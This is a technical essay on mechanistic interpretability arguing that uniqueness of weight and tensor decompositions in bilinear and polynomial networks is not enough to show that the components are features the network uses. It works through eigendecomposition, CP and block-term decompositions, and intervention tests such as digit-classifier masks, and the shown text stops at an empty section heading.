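# Evidence needed beyond uniqueness before trusting features from weight and tensor decompositions

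## Weight decompositions and the components they return

A neural network consists of weights, which are numbers set by training, and a rule for combining them with an input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inside of a trained network to work out what procedure it follows. A language model has millions or billions of weights, and nobody can make sense of them one by one, so researchers split them into simpler pieces and study those. One way to do this is a weight decomposition, which rewrites a matrix of weights, or a larger array of them, as a sum of simple terms.

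Some decompositions are provably unique, meaning that only one set of terms fits. Uniqueness alone does not show that these terms are the parts the network uses, though people are tempted to conclude this because the analyst has no say in which terms come out. The problem is easiest to study in bilinear layers, because one can write their whole computation as a single array of numbers and decompose it exactly.

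### Bilinear layers

About two thirds of the weights in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, sit in its multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). A plain MLP layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix and puts every entry of the result through a nonlinear function. The nonlinear function causes the trouble. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argued that with such a function in place, one has to run the layer on an input before one can know how the layer will treat that input, which is no explanation at all. Current language models mostly use a gated variant, which Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, describe: two matrices each multiply the input, one of the two results passes through a nonlinear function, and the layer then multiplies them element by element. A bilinear layer omits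 the nonlinear function:

g(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Here ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication and P is a third matrix that mixes the products into the output. Each row of W and the corresponding row of V form one hidden neuron, which multiplies two weighted sums of the input.

Omitting the nonlinear function seems to do little harm to performance. Sharkey summarises experiments by Noam Shazeer in which bilinear layers, in models of about 120 million parameters, did at least as well per parameter as plain MLPs and slightly worse than the best gated layers. Sharkey knew of no test at larger scales. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found that bilinear layers reached equal loss for equal training time and marginally worse loss for equal data. Still, deployed models mostly keep the nonlinear function, so results on bilinear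 layers largely concern networks that researchers trained to study them.

To see what the omission buys, write w_h and v_h for row h of W and of V. The k-th output is

g_k(x) = Σ_h P_kh (w_h·x)(v_h·x)

Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum over pairs of inputs:

g_k(x) = Σ_ij B_kij x_i x_j, with B_kij = Σ_h P_kh W_hi V_hj

The array B has three indices, one for the output and two for the inputs, so it is a third-order tensor (a matrix is a second-order one). The entry B_kij is the weight of the product x_i x_j in output k. Without biases, B fully specifies the layer. If the layer has biases, appending a constant 1 to the input lets B include them.

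Usually an analyst cares about one direction u in the output space, such as the direction for "3" in a digit classifier. Summing the slices of B, weighted by the entries of u, gives a square matrix Q, called the interaction matrix. The output along u is then xᵀQx.

Only the symmetric part of Q can affect the output, so about half of the information in Q is redundant. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(Q + Qᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, A = ½(Q − Qᵀ), for which Aᵀ = −A. Because xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx, so it must be zero. Pearce and colleagues therefore treat Q as symmetric from the start.

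A small case will be useful later. Take one hidden neuron with w = (1, −1) and v = (1, 1), and let its product be the output. It computes

(x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

For the input (3, 1), the product (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) is 2 × 4 = 8, which equals x₁² − x₂² = 9 − 1. The matrix wvᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its antisymmetric part has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and contributes x₁x₂ − x₂x₁, which is zero. This leaves the symmetric part, Q = diag(1, −1).

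Swapping w and v transposes wvᵀ but does not change Q. Doubling w and halving v changes neither wvᵀ nor Q. Both rewritings change the weights but not the function, so Q should stay the same. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, state the general result that two bilinear layers compute the same quadratic function exactly when their tensors have the same symmetric part. The symmetric tensor is therefore a canonical form, a standard way of writing the weights that is identical for all weights that compute the same function. It is also the same whether the example neuron is described as a difference times a sum or as one square minus another.

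### Three ways to take the tensor apart

The eigendecomposition works on Q, so the analyst must choose an output direction first. Because Q is symmetric, a standard theorem allows one to write

Q = Σ_i λ_i v_i v_iᵀ

where the eigenvectors v_i (no relation to the rows of V) are perpendicular directions of length one in the input space and the eigenvalues λ_i are ordinary real numbers. Each v_i v_iᵀ is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The output along u becomes Σ_i λ_i (v_i·x)², a weighted sum of squares with no cross-terms, so each eigenvector makes its contribution separately. The square has an odd consequence: an input that matches an eigenvector and an input that matches its negative produce the same response, while an input that overlaps with both its positive and its negative regions produces little. For the example neuron the eigendecomposition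 returns the direction (1, 0) with eigenvalue 1 and the direction (0, 1) with eigenvalue −1, in other words the two squares.

Truncation keeps only the components with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. This is justified because no matrix of the same rank approximates Q more closely. But this closeness is measured on the entries of Q and does not take into account the inputs the network receives in practice.

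What if there is no obvious output direction to choose? The higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD) takes in the whole tensor:

B_kij = Σ_pqr G_pqr A_kp C_iq D_jr

The higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD) returns three sets of perpendicular directions, as the columns of A (for outputs) and of C and D (for the two input slots), plus a smaller tensor G, the core, whose entries give how strongly each triple of directions interacts. Every column of A can combine with every column of C and D, so the terms do not separate into individual units as eigenvectors do. The format is also ambiguous, because one can multiply A by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the core. The HOSVD is one version, chosen by convention to have perpendicular columns and a core with certain regularities. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the factors and core values are not directly interpretable.

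As a shortcut, Pearce and colleagues merge the two input indices into one, which flattens B into a matrix with a row for each output. They then apply the ordinary singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms with perpendicular directions on both sides. Each term pairs an output direction with an interaction matrix, which they can then eigendecompose. The shortcut doesn't help with the example neuron, because it has only one output and the SVD returns Q again, up to scale.

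The CP decomposition (for "canonical polyadic") also takes in the whole tensor, and writes it as a sum of the fewest possible rank-one terms:

B = Σ_r a_r ∘ b_r ∘ c_r, with r running from 1 to R

The symbol ∘ is the outer product, so the entry of one term at position k, i, j is the product of the k-th entry of a_r, the i-th of b_r and the j-th of c_r. Each term has one output direction, a_r, and two input directions, b_r and c_r, and adds a_r (b_r·x)(c_r·x) to the output. The directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the input has dimensions. The rank of the tensor is the smallest number of terms, R, that reproduces it exactly.

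That contribution has exactly the form of a hidden neuron in a bilinear layer. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same correspondence for shallow polynomial networks, those whose nonlinear function is a polynomial. Their tensor has a CP form with one term per hidden neuron. CP is therefore the natural tool for recovering a network's own neurons from its function, but the result depends on which tensor is decomposed. Symmetrising the example neuron's wvᵀ leaves the function unchanged but turns one rank-one term into two, because the symmetric part, diag(1, −1), has rank two. Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues (2016) write this same matrix as e₁e₁ᵀ − e₂e₂ᵀ, where e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), when showing how to multiply complex numbers efficiently in *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning*.

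CP is awkward to compute because finding a tensor's rank is NP-hard and a best approximation with R terms does not always exist. No efficient general method for finding the rank is known, so practitioners choose R by rule of thumb. Tarasov and colleagues still call CP the natural choice when the factors are meant to be meaningful, because it is the only format they compare that has a uniqueness guarantee.

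### Why uniqueness looks like evidence

The appeal of that guarantee goes back to an old problem with matrices. Suppose a matrix X factors as ABᵀ. Then for any invertible matrix M of the right size,

X = ABᵀ = (AM)(M⁻¹Bᵀ)

and the new factors fit exactly as well as the old ones. Psychologists met this early, because factor analysis explains a table of people's test scores by a few underlying abilities. One analyst finds a verbal and a numerical ability; another rotates the factors and finds a general ability plus a leaning towards words over numbers. The table cannot decide between them. Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the Parafac Procedure*, argued that the usual rules for picking a rotation give no strong grounds for treating the chosen factors as explanatory, and proposed a way out for data with a third index, such as the same tests on several occasions.

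The third index helps because the same factors must account for every slice of the data, with only their strengths changing from slice to slice. A rotation that leaves one slice intact will generally change another. Sidiropoulos and colleagues call the CP decomposition of a low-rank tensor "essentially unique" under mild conditions, meaning that only the order of the terms and the scaling of vectors within each term remain free. A matrix factorisation has this property only if its rank is one or the analyst imposes extra constraints. *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul–Young Flattenings* (2024) draws the same contrast and adds that the tensor's rank must be small enough.

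The eigendecomposition avoids the rotation problem with an extra constraint, which is that the directions must be perpendicular. Training does not require a network's directions to be perpendicular, and Pearce and colleagues expect the constraint to make eigenvectors less interpretable when many eigenvalues matter.

If a layer's function determines its hidden neurons up to order and scale, then any correct decomposition of the tensor will find those neurons and no others. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) calls this property identifiability and describes it as critical to interpretability. We can reasonably hope that the components will then belong to the network rather than reflect the analyst's taste. But every uniqueness result takes the form of the decomposition as given, and someone has to choose that form.

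### Methods that learn their components

Much of the evidence that bilinear work lacks comes from three other families of methods, which find their components by training.

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a network's activations, the vectors it computes between input and output, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In language models, Pearce and colleagues choose u from these directions because a single middle layer has no ready-made outputs such as digits. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) describes a variant that replaces each direction with a product of two linear maps, the same form as a bilinear neuron.

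A transcoder is a sparse model trained to reproduce a layer's output from the layer's input while using few of its units at a time. Analysts then study the transcoder in place of the layer. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that the transcoder differs in form from the layer, which makes it hard to relate findings about the transcoder to the weights that do the computing.

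Parameter decomposition works on the weights of an ordinary trained network. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts that must add up to the original, and looks for a split in which the network needs only a few parts on any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presented an early version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presented a more scalable one, and Bushnaq and colleagues applied the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, so the choice must depend on the objectives used to train the decomposition, chiefly the requirement that few parts matter at a time.

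### Components and features

A component is any term that a decomposition returns, whatever its role in the network. A feature is a component that someone claims the network uses as a unit of computation. Arithmetic is enough to identify the components, but whether the network computes with them is an empirical question. In the example neuron, x₁² is a component of the eigendecomposition, but its status as a feature is open to dispute because the neuron as built multiplies a difference by a sum and never squares x₁.

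The literature is not strict about the distinction. Sharkey uses "features" to mean the computational roles or representations that a network assigns to directions in activation space, while Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, say they use the word loosely, for directions that appear interpretable. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* goes further and defines the network's "mechanisms" as the parts that meet its criteria, such as summing to the weights and having few in use on any input. Bushnaq and colleagues more cautiously call parts with the desired properties strong candidates for the true mechanisms, and concede in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

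Researchers have tried to show that components are features with four kinds of evidence, and Pearce and colleagues give an early example of each in their work on handwritten digits. In an intervention, researchers change or remove something that a component picks out and check whether the output moves as the component's supposed role implies. Pearce and colleagues, for example, computed patterns from eigenvectors and added them to images, which pushed a classifier towards a chosen wrong digit. Prediction on held-out inputs tests whether a few components can reproduce the network's behaviour on data not used in training, for instance whether a classifier cut down to its top eigenvectors still recognises new digits. Recurrence means that a matching component appears in a second, independently trained model, which Pearce and colleagues measured by comparing eigenvectors across training runs.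 In judgements of meaning, a person or a language model examines a component, or the inputs that activate it, and decides whether it stands for something recognisable, such as the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5.

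## What a uniqueness theorem proves and what it leaves undecided

A uniqueness theorem assumes a particular form of decomposition and a numerical condition. Such conditions are easy to meet, and random weights often do. The choice of form is a bigger problem, because the same function can have a unique decomposition in one form and a different unique decomposition in another.

### The conditions

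For the eigendecomposition of an interaction matrix Q, the condition is that no two eigenvalues are equal. (Repeated zeros do no harm, because their terms contribute nothing.) Each eigenvector then has only one possible direction, apart from its sign. If two eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors can be any two perpendicular directions in a certain plane. The simplest case is

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²

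where both eigenvalues are 1 and the directions on the right fit as well as those on the left. The example neuron, x₁² − x₂², has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so its eigenvectors are unique. Close but unequal eigenvalues also satisfy the theorem, although a slight change in the weights can then turn the eigenvectors a long way.

The CP decomposition needs a condition on three sets of vectors together: the output directions a_r and the input directions b_r and c_r. The best-known one, due to the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, uses a strict version of rank. The k-rank of a set of vectors is the largest k for which every choice of k vectors from the set is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Ordinary rank asks for only one such choice. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0) have rank two but k-rank one, because (2, 0) is a multiple of (1, 0). Write k_A, k_B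 and k_C for the k-ranks of the a, b and c vectors. If

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2

then the tensor has rank exactly R, and its R terms are unique up to order and scale.

Sidiropoulos and colleagues prove an easier case that makes the source of the uniqueness visible. Suppose there are as many terms as input dimensions, and take the slices of the tensor that belong to two different outputs. Both slices contain the same input vectors and differ only in how they weight them:

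S₁ = M D₁ Nᵀ and S₂ = M D₂ Nᵀ

The columns of M are the b vectors and the columns of N are the c vectors. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that hold each term's weight in the first and second output. If all these matrices have inverses, then

S₁ S₂⁻¹ = M D₁ D₂⁻¹ M⁻¹

N drops out, leaving an eigendecomposition whose eigenvectors are the b vectors. They need not be perpendicular, because S₁S₂⁻¹ is generally not symmetric. The eigenvalue for each term is the ratio of its two output weights, so the earlier condition that the eigenvalues be distinct now means that no two terms have proportional output weights.

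This also explains why two terms with the same output direction a are not unique. Their sum is a ∘ (b₁c₁ᵀ + b₂c₂ᵀ), and the matrix in brackets has rank two, so one can split it into two rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. This is true however many outputs there are. In the eigenvector argument, though, any term whose eigenvalue no other term shares is still unique.

Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Some decompositions with slightly more terms than it allows are not unique, but for almost all tensors, uniqueness holds with many more terms. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* puts the limit for an I × I × I tensor at roughly I²/3 terms.

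### A small bilinear layer

What do these conditions say about a real bilinear layer? The calculation that follows is a worked illustration, not a published result. Take a layer with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and h hidden neurons. Before anyone symmetrises it, its tensor is

B = Σ_r p_r ∘ w_r ∘ v_r, with r running from 1 to h

where p_r is the column of P that carries neuron r to the output. Assume that the weights are generic, which means that they avoid a set of special values so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing in it. Any ten vectors in ten dimensions are then independent, so each k-rank is the smaller of 10 and h. With two to ten neurons, Kruskal's condition reads 3h ≥ 2h + 2, which always holds. With more than ten it reads 30 ≥ 2h + 2, which holds up to h = 14. (The finer results in the *Low-Rank* review extend this to 34.)

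The unique terms are the neurons. An algorithm that finds them returns the rows of W and V and the columns of P, which the analyst could have read directly from the weights. Uniqueness also does not require training. A layer of random numbers meets the condition with probability one, and its decomposition is as unique as that of a layer that recognises digits. The same holds for eigenvectors, since a random symmetric matrix has distinct eigenvalues with probability one. Uniqueness alone therefore cannot distinguish learnt structure from noise, which is one reason to run any test of components on untrained networks as well.

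There is a further catch. The calculation used the tensor before symmetrisation, but the function determines only the symmetric part. Symmetrising splits each neuron into two terms, as it did the example neuron:

½ p_r ∘ w_r ∘ v_r + ½ p_r ∘ v_r ∘ w_r

The matrix in the two input slots now has rank two unless w_r and v_r are parallel. The layer has 2h terms, and every output vector occurs twice, so k_A = 1. The other two k-ranks are at most 2h, so the total is at most 4h + 1. The condition requires 4h + 2, so it fails for every layer of this kind. A weaker condition would not help, because the repeated output vector is enough to rule out uniqueness. If a shorter list of terms also reproduces the symmetric tensor, the CP decomposition does not contain the neurons' terms.

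The most one can hope for is that the pair is unique as a block, meaning the output vector p_r together with its rank-two matrix. Block-term decompositions start from this idea. In the general version that Tarasov and colleagues describe, each term is a small Tucker decomposition, the format to which the HOSVD belongs, with its own core. The version that suits bilinear layers goes by the name LL1, because each block has rank L in the two input slots and rank one in the output slot:

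B = Σ_r a_r ∘ M_r, where each matrix M_r has rank L

A single symmetrised neuron has L = 2. Two neurons that write to the same output direction merge into one block of rank up to four, which seems sensible if later layers respond to the output direction. Uniqueness conditions exist for block-term decompositions of third-order tensors, but they cover only whole blocks. The analyst has to choose the block ranks beforehand and still has to decide how to split each M_r.

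### Rival decompositions of one neuron

The choice inside a block is real, as the example neuron, x₁² − x₂², shows.

Suppose an analyst decomposes the function x₁² − x₂². If the analyst requires a weighted sum of squares along perpendicular directions, the only answer is x₁ and x₂. If the analyst instead requires a product of two weighted sums, the form in which a bilinear layer computes, the factors are x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. These are also unique up to order and scale, because a polynomial factors in only one way. Each direction in one answer lies at 45 degrees to both directions in the other.

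Now keep the squares but drop the requirement that the directions be perpendicular. For every number t,

x₁² − x₂² = (cosh t·x₁ + sinh t·x₂)² − (sinh t·x₁ + cosh t·x₂)²

Expanding the right-hand side cancels the cross-terms, and the rest follows from cosh² t − sinh² t = 1. Setting t = 0 gives the eigenvectors. Setting t = ln 2 gives cosh t = 5/4 and sinh t = 3/4, so the two sums for the input (3, 1) are 4.5 and 3.5. Their squares differ by 20.25 − 12.25 = 8, which is what the original neuron computes. Infinitely many such pairs give the same output, so the output is no reason to prefer one over another.

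Eigenvectors generally differ from neurons' weight vectors, not just in this example. If w and v have length one, multiplying ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ) by w + v returns w + v times ½(1 + w·v), and multiplying it by w − v returns w − v times ½(w·v − 1). The eigenvectors of a single bilinear neuron therefore lie along the sum and the difference of its weight vectors, and they lie along the weight vectors only if the two are parallel. In a layer with many neurons, Q is the sum of all their matrices, and its eigenvectors also mix neurons.

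The product form is arguably a good description of how the layer works, because the layer does multiply. But two squared neurons with output weights 1 and −1 would compute the same function, and the two networks could not be told apart from their inputs and outputs alone. One could prefer the product form because it matches the architecture, or the eigendecomposition because its terms do not interact, which is convenient, but neither reason comes from a uniqueness theorem.

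### Deep polynomial networks

The situation looks better for networks whose neurons compute squares or higher powers. A squared neuron is a bilinear neuron with w = v, so its term p ∘ w ∘ w is already symmetric and doesn't split in two. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* studies networks that alternate linear maps with a step that raises every entry to a fixed power r. Such a network's function stays the same if we reorder the neurons in a layer, or if we multiply a neuron's input weights by a nonzero number and divide its output weights by the r-th power of that number. The paper calls a network's representation unique if every other set of weights with the same function, in an architecture of the same shape, differs only by these changes.

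For one hidden layer with d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden neurons and d₂ outputs, almost all choices of weights give a unique representation if

r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₂, d₁)) / (min(d₁, d₀) − 1)

This is Kruskal's condition applied to a tensor of order r + 1. With squared activations (r = 2), ten inputs and ten outputs, it allows up to 14 hidden neurons, the same number as before. But this result applies to the function the network computes, not only to a particular set of weights, so one could in principle recover every hidden neuron from input-output behaviour alone.

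For deeper networks, the paper's main theorem lets one check uniqueness two layers at a time. It treats each pair of consecutive layers as a small network, with its input width reduced to the narrowest width in the full network up to that point. If every small network passes, so does the full network. Almost any network whose layers never widen therefore passes with squares or higher powers, provided it has at least two outputs. A network with a single output needs a last power of three or more, because with squares the last step would involve only one matrix, which has the rotation problem. Layers can also widen again after a narrow point, within limits. For example, with squares and a narrowest layer of 10 neurons, later hidden layers can have up to 45.

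For deep networks, however, the theorem proves only the weaker property of *finite* identifiability, meaning that almost all weights have finitely many genuinely different alternatives rather than infinitely many. The paper conjectures that there are no alternatives at all, but does not prove it. It also gives an example, a function with the two outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)², in which two alternatives exist although every two-layer part is unique.

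One network squares x₁ and x₂, takes the sum and difference, and squares again. The other computes the same two outputs but begins by squaring x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Half the sum of these squares is x₁² + x₂², and half their difference is 2x₁x₂. The network squares both and gets the second output by subtraction, since (x₁² + x₂²)² − 4x₁²x₂² = (x₁² − x₂²)². The first layer of each network thus contains one of the two alternative pairs of directions from the example neuron. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the conjecture concerns almost all weights and these are special. It should still worry anyone who hopes to find tidy algorithms, since weights that implement a tidy algorithm are also special and may lie close to an exception.

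The form that a uniqueness theorem assumes also includes the layer widths. The same paper proves that if one neuron is added to any hidden layer, the new architecture can represent the old function in infinitely many ways. It also raises the possibility that a network with layer widths 2, 4, 4, 2 could shrink to either 2, 3, 4, 2 or 2, 4, 3, 2, with an identifiable representation in each. When an analyst prunes a trained network before reading off its neurons, the choice of what to prune may therefore determine which representation they find.

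### A canonical form for several bilinear layers

These theorems don't cover deep networks of product neurons, the kind researchers in this area mostly train. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) offers a canonical form for these networks, called χ-nets, instead of a uniqueness theorem. A χ-net is a stack of bilinear layers between two linear maps. Each bilinear layer uses its input twice, so the network can be unfolded into a tree with two copies of each layer's input. In this form the whole network is one large tensor, made up of smaller ones joined at "bonds", the vector spaces between consecutive layers.

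Their algorithm is called ODT, for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation. It starts from layers with symmetric tensors and runs as follows.

1. Orthogonalisation works from the input upwards. It flattens each layer's tensor into a matrix with one row per output and factors that matrix as RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length one. Q stays as the new layer, while R moves up into both input slots of the next layer. The network computes the same function as before, and everything that is not orthogonal ends up in the top map.
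2. Diagonalisation works from the top down. At each bond it computes a Gram matrix, which records how strongly the complete tensor depends on each direction at that bond and how much the directions overlap. At the top this is just the last map's transpose times the map itself, and each lower Gram matrix follows from the one above it. The eigenvectors of the Gram matrix become the new axes of the bond, in order of importance.
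3. Truncation drops the least important axes. If the loss at every bond is small enough, the complete tensor changes by no more than a chosen relative error.

A separate SVD of each layer may include many directions that the layer uses but the rest of the network ignores. Dooms and colleagues compared the two approaches on a model with three bilinear layers, a hidden width of 256 and about 85% accuracy on photographs of house numbers. They measured the effective dimension of each bond, which is roughly the number of directions with appreciable weight.

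| Bond | SVD of each layer | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nearest the input) | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The drop from 83.4 to 2.1 is large, and truncating the model accordingly reduces accuracy only slightly, but part of the drop comes from the constant 1 that the model appends to its input. Products with that constant make up about 90% of the norm of the interaction matrices in the first two layers, so those layers are nearly linear and the constant dominates the count. When Dooms and colleagues left it out, the effective dimension was about 14 at every layer, which they take to reflect the data. That is still far below what the SVD gave, but the result comes from one small model.

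The ODT axes are unique up to sign if the eigenvalues at each bond are distinct. The tree format itself has no uniqueness property, so ODT gets a single answer as the HOSVD does, by requiring perpendicular axes and ranking them by their share of the tensor's norm. Like the truncation of Q, this ranking ignores which inputs occur in practice, and the error bound applies to the tensor, not to the model's loss. Bringing the dataset into the decomposition was still work in progress when the paper appeared. Such a canonical form is valuable because it removes arbitrary differences between two descriptions of a network, but it could do this just as well with axes that the network does not compute with.

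### Approximate decompositions

All the theorems so far concern exact decompositions with the right number of terms, which is the tensor's rank. An exact fit is impossible with fewer terms, and with more it isn't unique unless the analyst adds constraints. The rank is hard to compute and can't be determined from the tensor's size alone. Sidiropoulos and colleagues report that a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of random normal numbers has rank two with probability π/4, about 79%, and rank three otherwise. However, if the analyst already has an exact decomposition into R terms whose vectors satisfy Kruskal's condition, that proves the rank is R.

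Researchers usually want a short list of terms that comes close, however, and a standard example from Sidiropoulos and colleagues shows why CP may offer no closest list. It translates into a bilinear layer with two inputs and two outputs, which computes 2x₁x₂ and x₁². Its symmetric tensor has rank three. Two terms can nevertheless come as close as one likes. Choose a large number n, and let the terms be the squares (x₁ + x₂/n)² and x₁². The first output is

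n(x₁ + x₂/n)² − n x₁² = 2x₁x₂ + x₂²/n

and the second is

(x₁ + x₂/n)² = x₁² + 2x₁x₂/n + x₂²/n²

For the input (3, 1) the correct outputs are 6 and 9. With n = 100, the first output is 906.01 − 900 = 6.01 and the second is about 9.06. With n = 1,000, the first is 9,006.001 − 9,000 = 6.001. A larger n always gives a smaller error, so there is no best pair, and the terms that almost cancel keep growing. A fitting algorithm will stop at some finite n and return two huge components that point in nearly the same direction. Removing either one would make the output badly wrong, and an incautious analyst could conclude from this that the component is important.

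Tarasov and colleagues point out that for a fixed number of terms, two or more, the tensors without a best approximation can fill a positive volume, so a random tensor can have a nonzero chance of being one of them. The usual remedies are to require perpendicular or non-negative vectors, or to penalise large terms during fitting. These give a definite answer, but the answer depends on the remedy. Sidiropoulos and colleagues warn that a penalty without proper justification can produce "artificial results and a false sense of security". Truncating an eigendecomposition avoids the problem but forces the directions to be perpendicular.

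### What uniqueness is good for

*Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* claims that uniqueness has a "direct implication" for how interpretable a network is. Pearce and colleagues are more guarded. They inspected the eigenvectors of trained models and found many that looked meaningful, but they list as a limitation that eigenvectors are not guaranteed to be monosemantic, meaning that each responds to only one recognisable thing.

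The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because they use "interpretable" in two senses. Uniqueness makes a factor interpretable in the sense that one can read it as a definite parameter of the model, within the chosen form. It has no bearing on whether the factor stands for something or whether the network uses it as a unit, as the random layer shows. Practical experience supports this distinction. Some researchers who work on tensor networks report struggling to find a decomposition with meaningful terms. They suspect LL1 blocks would fit better than CP or Tucker terms, and they find that perpendicular axes make it hard to get a description with both few components and few connections between them.

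Uniqueness does give analysts a definite object to test. Two groups that decompose the same weights in the same exact form will get the same components, so any disagreement will be about what a component does, not which component they mean. Uniqueness also makes a failed test informative. When factors are free to rotate, an analyst whose component fails can keep trying other rotations and will eventually find one that passes. A unique decomposition leaves no other rotation to try, so if the component doesn't play its supposed role, the analyst has to give up the claim or argue openly for a different form.

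## Evidence from interventions

If removing a component changes a network's output, that alone is little evidence that the network uses the component. In any exact additive decomposition, removing a term changes the output by exactly that term.

The example neuron, x₁² − x₂², shows how this can mislead. At the input (1, 1) its output is 0, and removing the negative eigenvector term, −x₂², raises the output by 1. In the rewriting with t = 1, the negative term is −(sinh 1·x₁ + cosh 1·x₂)², which equals −e² at this input, so removing it raises the output by about 7.4. In general the increase is exp(2t), which can be any positive number depending on the choice of t. The neuron as built computes (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂), which is 0 · 2 at this input, so removing the whole neuron changes nothing. An analyst who ranked components by effect size would therefore rank an arbitrary rewriting first and the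 actual neuron last.

In a deeper network, later layers transform the change caused by removing a term, so the analyst can't read off the size of its effect on the output in advance. But an effect on the final output still shows only that the later layers pass on some of the change, which could easily be true of a term the analyst made up. A useful test therefore starts by predicting which inputs should be affected, and how, and which should not, if the component has its claimed role. It also needs controls, which are interventions of similar size that should have less effect if the claim is right.

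### Ablation, steering and weight editing

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a component. If a component tracks open brackets, removing it should make the network worse at closing them without otherwise changing its text. A lack of effect is harder to interpret, because networks sometimes do the same job in several places and another component can compensate for the one removed.

In steering, the researcher adds a component's direction to the input or activations and checks whether the behaviour appears. This can show that the component is enough to cause the behaviour, but a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output somehow, so it is important to compare the effect with that of other pushes. In weight editing, the researcher permanently changes what a component responds to or what it writes. The researcher then has to predict, from the component's supposed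 role, how the network will behave on every input, including those the edit shouldn't affect.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) give a good example of controls in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, although they decompose the effects of hidden units rather than weights. They estimated how much each hidden unit of an image classifier, ResNet-50, contributed to the network's top output. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contribute together, where a channel is a set of units that apply the same filter. For each of 1,000 image classes, they chose the group that best tracked the class and either removed its most heavily weighted channels or kept only those.

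When Melander and colleagues removed the 2% of channels selected for the class "black widow", accuracy on black widows fell greatly and other classes were largely unharmed. Keeping only the selected channels gave a network that could recognise the chosen class and little else. They repeated the tests with a random other class as a control and with groups derived from activations, where they had to remove more channels to destroy a class. Some of their method's advantage over the activation groups is to be expected, because it selects channels by their estimated effect on the output, which is also what the tests measured, so the comparison with other classes is more informative.

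### Masks for handwritten digits

In bilinear layers, the main intervention on components is a form of steering at the input. Pearce and colleagues used patterns they call masks to push their classifier towards a chosen wrong digit. They constructed the masks from the weights alone, with no training and no runs of the model.

The obvious mask is the eigenvector itself. But eigenvectors that belong to different digits can overlap, so adding one may also activate others. To avoid this, Pearce and colleagues took a set of ten top positive eigenvectors and computed the pseudoinverse of the matrix that contains them, a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that aren't square. It supplies one mask per eigenvector, and each mask m_i satisfies

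v_i·m_i = 1 and v_j·m_i = 0 for every other j in the set

Adding s m_i to an image x raises v_i·x by s and leaves the other nine overlaps unchanged. The eigenvector's contribution to the output, λ_i(v_i·x)², therefore changes by λ_i s(2v_i·x + s). If λ_i and s are positive, the contribution increases unless v_i·x ≤ −s/2.

A mask made this way need not look like its eigenvector. Suppose there are only two eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The mask for (1, 0) is (1, −4/3), since 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 4/3 = 0. The mask's largest entry in magnitude is where the eigenvector is zero. For the digits, Pearce and colleagues show an eigenvector that resembles a 3 and a mask computed from it that works but does not resemble a 3.

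The test used a model trained on images with added random noise, which should make it harder to fool. The baseline was the same masks with their pixels randomly shuffled, which keeps the pixel values, and so the overall strength, but destroys the pattern. Averaged over masks from the top three eigenvectors, accuracy fell significantly more with the real masks than with the shuffled ones, and the model more often mistook the images for the intended digit.

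The shuffled masks are a rather weak control for this model because they look like pixel noise, which it had learnt to cope with. A smooth random pattern, or a mask from another digit's eigenvector, would have been a stronger control. The rise in errors towards the intended digit is better evidence, because we would not expect a pattern that merely disrupted the image to shift errors towards that digit in particular.

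In a second version, Pearce and colleagues used a model trained without noise. Its eigenvectors put weight on scattered pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Even when restricted to outer pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of the images, the mask caused more misclassifications than random baselines did. This prediction, based on the eigenvectors before the test, was risky because few people would guess that changing pixels almost no digit touches could change the label.

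So the eigenvectors contain true and useful information about the classifier. But a successful mask doesn't show that they are the classifier's units, because it tests how the function responds along a direction, and the function is the same in every exact decomposition. In the example neuron, pushing the input along x₁ raises the output, but so does pushing it along the first direction of the t = 1 rewriting, at least when the input is (1, 0).

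### Removing parts in any combination

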